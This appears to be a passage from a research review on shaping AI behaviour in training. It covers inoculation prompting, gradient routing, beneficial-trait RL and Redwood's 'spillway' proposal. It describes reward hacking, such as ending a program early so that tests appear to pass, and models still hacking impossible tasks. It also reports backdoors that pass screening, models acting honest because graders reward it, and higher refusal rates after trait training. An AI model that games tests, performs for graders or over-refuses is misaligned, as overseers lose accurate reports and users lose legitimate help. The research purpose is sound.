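Filtering out a document removes its update but doesn't replace it. If a developer deletes every story about a scheming machine, the model must still make predictions when a prompt puts an AI system in a difficult position, and those predictions will depend on the rest of its training data. Adding examples of AI systems behaving well in such positions supplies the missing behaviour. This may be why *Alignment Pretraining* found that documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced misaligned choices much more than filtering did.

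The same experiments suggest that good examples can come late. After post-training, models that had seen them only at the end of pretraining did as well as models that had seen them throughout. But later training can undo what a model learns from documents. In the trading-crew experiment of Baines and colleagues, conflicting decisions in 2% of the fine-tuning examples removed most of the effect. A developer who adds documents about good behaviour therefore needs to check that later examples don't contradict them.

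Filters can also remove useful data. A model trained without deceptive messages may be worse at recognising them, just as the small OLMo model trained only on harmless Reddit sentences didn't get better at spotting toxic ones.

Filters also miss harmful data that they can't detect. The number sequences that carried a preference for owls would pass any check of their meaning. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) found that poisoned fine-tuning data with almost no visible effect at first could have a strong effect during ordinary RL, and that current screening tools didn't reliably detect the problem.

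### Limiting what the update can reach

A loss mask lets a developer keep a bad passage in the training data as context for the text that follows it. For example, a transcript might show a coding agent deleting the wrong file, noticing the mistake and restoring the file. If the developer masks the deletion but not the recovery, the model learns to recover from such a mistake without learning to make it. The toxic-language experiment is the best evidence that this can work, because the model trained with masking got better at recognising toxic language without writing more of it.

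The method requires someone to mark the bad passages, and the model trains as usual on any passage they miss. Masked text can also still do harm as context. When Yuan, Lin and colleagues masked the incorrect words in a training set, masking undid none of that harm.

Another option is to train the model on the passage but let only some of its weights change. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, the program sets chosen parts of the gradient to zero before the update:

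$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \,(m \odot \nabla L)$$

Here $m$ has a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The developer can use a different $m$ for each kind of example.

Suppose a model's tendency to cheat on coding problems is $a + b$, where $a$ comes from its general weights and $b$ from a small reserved group. Both start at 0, and training on cheating examples pushes the total towards 1. On examples labelled as cheating, training changes only $b$, which rises to 1. If an unlabelled cheating example appears later, the model already predicts it, so no error remains to change $a$. The developer can then delete the reserved weights, and the tendency returns to 0.

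Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Inoculation Prompting* as the network absorbing a trait into a specific area. In the simple example, the method works only if $b$ learns first. If the unlabelled examples come first, $a$ rises to 1 and deleting $b$ achieves nothing. Deleting the reserved weights would also remove any useful skill learned there.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

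Inoculation prompting uses an instruction in the prompt for the same purpose as the reserved weights. The developer leaves the bad answers in the training data but adds an instruction that asks for them, then removes the instruction when people use the model. Tan and colleagues published the idea in October 2025, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues in *Inoculation Prompting*. The two groups had worked on it separately and agreed on a name.

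For example, suppose a problem asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and shows one test, in which the list is 3, 9, 4 and the right answer is 9. The solution in the training data returns 9 for every list. A competent programmer would be unlikely to write this in response to the ordinary prompt, so the model has to change a good deal to make it likely. If the prompt also asks for code that passes the test shown and fails on everything else, the same function is a correct answer, and a model that follows instructions would already have given it a high probability.

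A small calculation shows how much difference this can make. Let $b$ be the log-odds that the model writes such code after an ordinary prompt, and let $c$ be the amount that the instruction adds:

$$p_{\text{ordinary}} = \sigma(b), \qquad p_{\text{instructed}} = \sigma(b + c)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts log-odds to a probability. Suppose $b$ starts at −3, a probability of about 5%, and the instruction adds $c = 5$, which raises the probability to about 88%. With a step size of 1, training on an example with the ordinary prompt raises $b$ by 1 minus the model's probability of the bad code, or 0.95. Training on an example with the instruction raises $b$ by only 0.12, because the model already gives the bad code a high probability. It also raises $c$ by 0.12, so half of the total change goes to $c$.

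The table shows what happens if training continues until the model gives the bad code a probability of 99% on the training prompts:

| Instruction in the training prompts | Probability of bad code on those prompts, before training | Probability of bad code after an ordinary prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 99% |
| An irrelevant one, which adds nothing at first | 5% | 69% |
| One that asks for the bad code | 88% | 15% |

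The irrelevant instruction helps a little because the model comes to associate it with cheating. The relevant one helps much more but doesn't prevent all of the change. If training continues until the model reaches 99.9% on its training prompts, the last figure rises from 15% to 37%.

This is close to Tan and colleagues' explanation, that the instruction makes the data less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change how it responds to every prompt. To test this, they taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish with the instruction "You are Bob." The model learned to use capitals but was much less likely to use Spanish by default, as if the instruction had asked for Spanish directly. A similar test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect, so a learned association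 doesn't always work as well as a direct request.

### Tests on bad data

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of flawed data. In the coding test, every training solution cheated in the way described above. A Qwen model trained without inoculation learned to cheat. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, although it had seen no correct ones in the training data. It had presumably learned the format and syntax of an answer from the bad solutions. Irrelevant instructions, such as one against using C#, did much worse.

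In another experiment, a Llama model learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned the ambiance was positive. The test reviews reversed this pattern. Including an instruction that described the pattern during training prevented most of the drop in accuracy that the reversal would otherwise have caused. The method also reduced harassment in a model trained on toxic Reddit replies and flattery in one trained on conversations where the user was always right.

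In the flattery test, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked well, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well.

Tan and colleagues applied the method to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and found that including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misaligned answers to other questions. The model still wrote insecure code after the instruction was removed, perhaps because the instruction described a malicious character rather than a coding habit. So a developer can reduce broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow coding behavior. A control instruction that mentioned code but no flaws did not have this benefit.

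The same instruction also worked on data with no harmful content. Tan and colleagues found that training on answers that express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, also made the model somewhat misaligned. They suggest that the model associates such answers with ill intent, and that the instruction accounts for that intent.

In Anthropic's reward-hacking study, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the idea in RL. They found that telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment that otherwise came with learning to hack.

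### Where inoculation fails

The developer has to know about the bad behaviour in advance, and the model has to respond to the instruction. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several instructions before training and choosing the one that produces the most bad behaviour. In four of five cases, the amount of bad behaviour an instruction produced was a fairly good guide to how well it protected the model, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The guide failed for the Qwen base model in the coding test, where no instruction produced any cheating before training, yet some still protected the model. That result doesn't fit well with the simple calculation, but the base model may have learned to follow instructions during fine-tuning.

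Models trained to refuse harmful requests have the opposite problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to bring out bad medical advice or broader misalignment, possibly because the models rejected them. The paper needed ten versions of one instruction to find a stronger one, which asked for "a villainous and wicked advisor".

The trait may also be easy to bring back. Tan and colleagues found that a short system prompt about the security of the model's code could still make an inoculated model broadly misaligned. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked to, and one of those two also complied more with unrelated harmful requests. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples of refusals to the training data.

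In preliminary experiments, longer training weakened the protection on the coding and Reddit data. Wichers and colleagues think the model gradually loses its original understanding of the instruction. Another possible reason, based on the calculation above, is that the small updates to default behaviour add up.

RL makes this harder because the instruction affects the model's attempts as well as the updates. A model told that cheating is fine will cheat more, and training will reinforce the cheating. One remedy is to generate answers with the ordinary prompt and add the instruction only for the update. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found that varying the prompts this way could reduce exploitation of flawed rewards.

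Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* collects evidence that inoculation isn't enough in RL. The models in Anthropic's study still became somewhat misaligned and kept hacking after training, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic probably trained with the method, still hacks on impossible tasks. If every training prompt recommends hacking, a model doesn't need to read the recommendation, so RL may favour a model that hacks regardless of the prompt.

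### Imitation, comparison or reward

Inoculation changes what an example teaches while keeping the objective the same. Changing the objective is a more drastic step. Imitation, as in supervised fine-tuning, strengthens everything that makes the example more likely, including habits nobody meant to teach. Preference tuning moves the weights roughly in the direction

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(y_{\text{better}} \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x)$$

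Training a model to prefer one answer over another teaches it little about anything the two answers share, such as politeness. But if the better answer is both more honest and longer, training favours length as well as honesty. For Olmo 3, a large model wrote the better answers and a small one wrote the worse ones, so training could have favoured any difference between the two models' answers.

In RL the model writes the answers itself, so it doesn't copy another writer's habits. RL strengthens whatever tends to go with a high score, which may be the behaviour the designers wanted or a way to exploit the grader. Most of the RL in the experiments so far rewarded correct answers or passed tests, but a developer can also reward good character directly.

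### OpenAI's beneficial-trait study

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested this at OpenAI. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in one of 12 domains. In one, a manager wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. An answer scores higher if it finds a safer way or limits the update to a few robots, and if it states the remaining risk.

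These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary RL tasks. The researchers compared the resulting model with a baseline that started from the same model and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on ordinary tasks. The trait model did better on 44 of 53 tests, most of which other people had built for other purposes, and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher.

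They then varied the 5% to find out what had caused the improvement:

| Conversations in the 5% | What the grader rewarded | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests, significantly on 30 |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, significantly on 14 |
| All except health and science | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental health tests |
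| All 12 domains | General helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 tests |

Jagadeesh and colleagues say in their summary that the health-only result surprised them. Rewarding honest and careful answers about health raised the model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks from 0.136 to 0.400. That score is still low, but none of the health conversations were about code. The result looks like emergent misalignment in reverse, with narrow training changing the assistant's character.

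The last row is the most informative control because it used the same conversations as the first row and changed only the scoring. Rewarding the traits produced seven significant improvements on the same 10 tests, and the conversations alone can't explain those gains.

Some of the gain could come from the trait model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on graduate-level science questions and on coding, where the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software tasks, rose from 23.4% to 30.5%.

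The traits also made the model harder to corrupt. Prompting the models to give bad medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trait model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both responded about equally well to a prompt for better guidance. In a separate test, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the trait model on harmful medical advice, and its behavior on other topics ended up much less misaligned than a comparison model's. But the comparison model had not been through any RL, so ordinary RL might have given the same protection.

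It is harder to tell why the model behaves better. It may have become more honest, or it may have learned that graders like honesty. Both would raise its scores, and 5% of its training had rewarded that second inference. OpenAI reported that late in the o3 training run, a model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, so a good result on an honesty test doesn't establish the motive. To check whether the model was only performing well on artificial tests, Jagadeesh and colleagues used 16 tests drawn from real conversations with users. The trait model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 points, much less than on the whole set. A more direct check would be to give copies of the trait model opposite beliefs about graders, as in the o3 experiment.

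### An open replication

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own training data and environments because OpenAI hadn't published its own. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt. They also mixed in ordinary RL tasks with answers that a program could check. The main results replicated, as the model improved on the traits in domains it hadn't trained on, did better on alignment tests and became more resistant to harmful persona prompts.

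The results were much weaker for two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that the models had less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible, because a prompt has no effect on the weights if all 16 attempts get the same score. Harder conversations or stricter criteria might restore the effect. Until someone shows this, the replication supports the original finding for one model, and we don't know how widely it applies.

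### A harmless outlet for reward-seeking

All these methods are meant to prevent bad motives. Redwood Research assumes that flawed rewards will sometimes produce them anyway, and proposes a way to control which ones. Developers would give a model a "spillway motivation", a wish to score well on the current task by whatever criteria the developer states. The name comes from the spillways that release excess water safely from dams. When RL rewards a hack, the update should strengthen this wish rather than something more dangerous, such as a desire for power. Developers could introduce the motivation before RL, for example with synthetic documents that compare scores to school grades.

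If a model wants a high score, that wish has to be easy to satisfy. Suppose a model can't fix a program but can make the tests appear to pass by ending the program early. If it expects a score of 1 for the trick and 0 for admitting failure, wanting a high score gives it a reason to use the trick. Now suppose that, after training, the developer tells the model it will get the maximum score whatever it does. Both options then score 1, so the choice depends on the model's other motives. This works only if the model believes the developer and still has some good motives.

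The second requirement may be harder to meet. Wanting a high score is enough to produce high-scoring behaviour, so this motive could displace the model's better ones during RL. It would also interfere with later training in good values, because a score-seeking model would give the right answers without adopting the values behind them. Skills the model learned in pursuit of a score might not be available once it no longer cares about scores.

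Redwood Research also points out that the promise of a maximum score wouldn't stop a hack that had become a reflex. Telling a model that score-seeking is acceptable could make it hack earlier and more often in training, and a model with a single aim might plan deception better than one with a collection of habits. The proposal was published while its first experiments were still running. These risks are a reason not to use the proposal if a developer can produce a well-motivated model by other means.

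### Is data or reward the stronger lever?

The spillway proposal relies on motives that a model has before RL begins. Researchers disagree about how much those starting motives matter compared with the rewards that follow.

The argument for data is strongest when two motives earn the same reward. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, each step changes the logit of motive $i$ in proportion to

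$$\pi_i \,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of attempts in which the motive operates, $r_i$ is its average reward and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. Suppose the model fails in 70% of its attempts, succeeds in 20% because it wants to help, and succeeds in 10% because it wants a high score. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.3. The logit of the wish to help rises by 0.14, and that of the wish for a high score by 0.07. The wish to help was twice as common at the start and is now about 2.15 times as common, and its lead keeps growing. If the two shares had been the other way round, the wish for a high score would have pulled ahead instead.

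The success rate would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the training results which motive was becoming dominant. On this view, the text and examples used before RL largely determine what the model pursues. Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models, though they had deliberately used SFT to give the models the mixture of motives.

There is also evidence that a text's content matters beyond the behaviour it demonstrates. Kutasov and colleagues, as cited by Jagadeesh and colleagues, found that documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour improved results on new tests more than demonstrations alone did.

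The argument for reward starts from cases where the bad motive scores better. Suppose honest work solves 80% of the coding problems and a hack passes all of them. A model that starts with very little hacking will learn honest work first, because there is more of it to reinforce. But the hack still earns more reward, so the good start only slows its growth, and with enough training the model eventually learns to hack. In small batches, a few lucky hacks early on can also push a run toward hacking.

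*Physics of RL* argues the same for reward-seeking, which sufficiently varied tasks can favour even if it is rare at first. The helpfulness control in OpenAI's study is also evidence that reward matters, since the same conversations produced no significant gain when the grader rewarded something else. But that experiment held the starting model fixed, so it can't show that earlier data matters less than reward. The weaker results on Nemotron and Inkling suggest that the starting model matters too.

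These arguments apply to different situations. If two motives score equally well, the reward can't distinguish them, so a developer has to rely on data. If a bad motive scores higher, good data only delays that motive, and the developer needs to fix the grader before it takes hold. The disagreement is about which situation is more common in the training of large models, and how long good data can delay a bad motive. Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures could help settle this.
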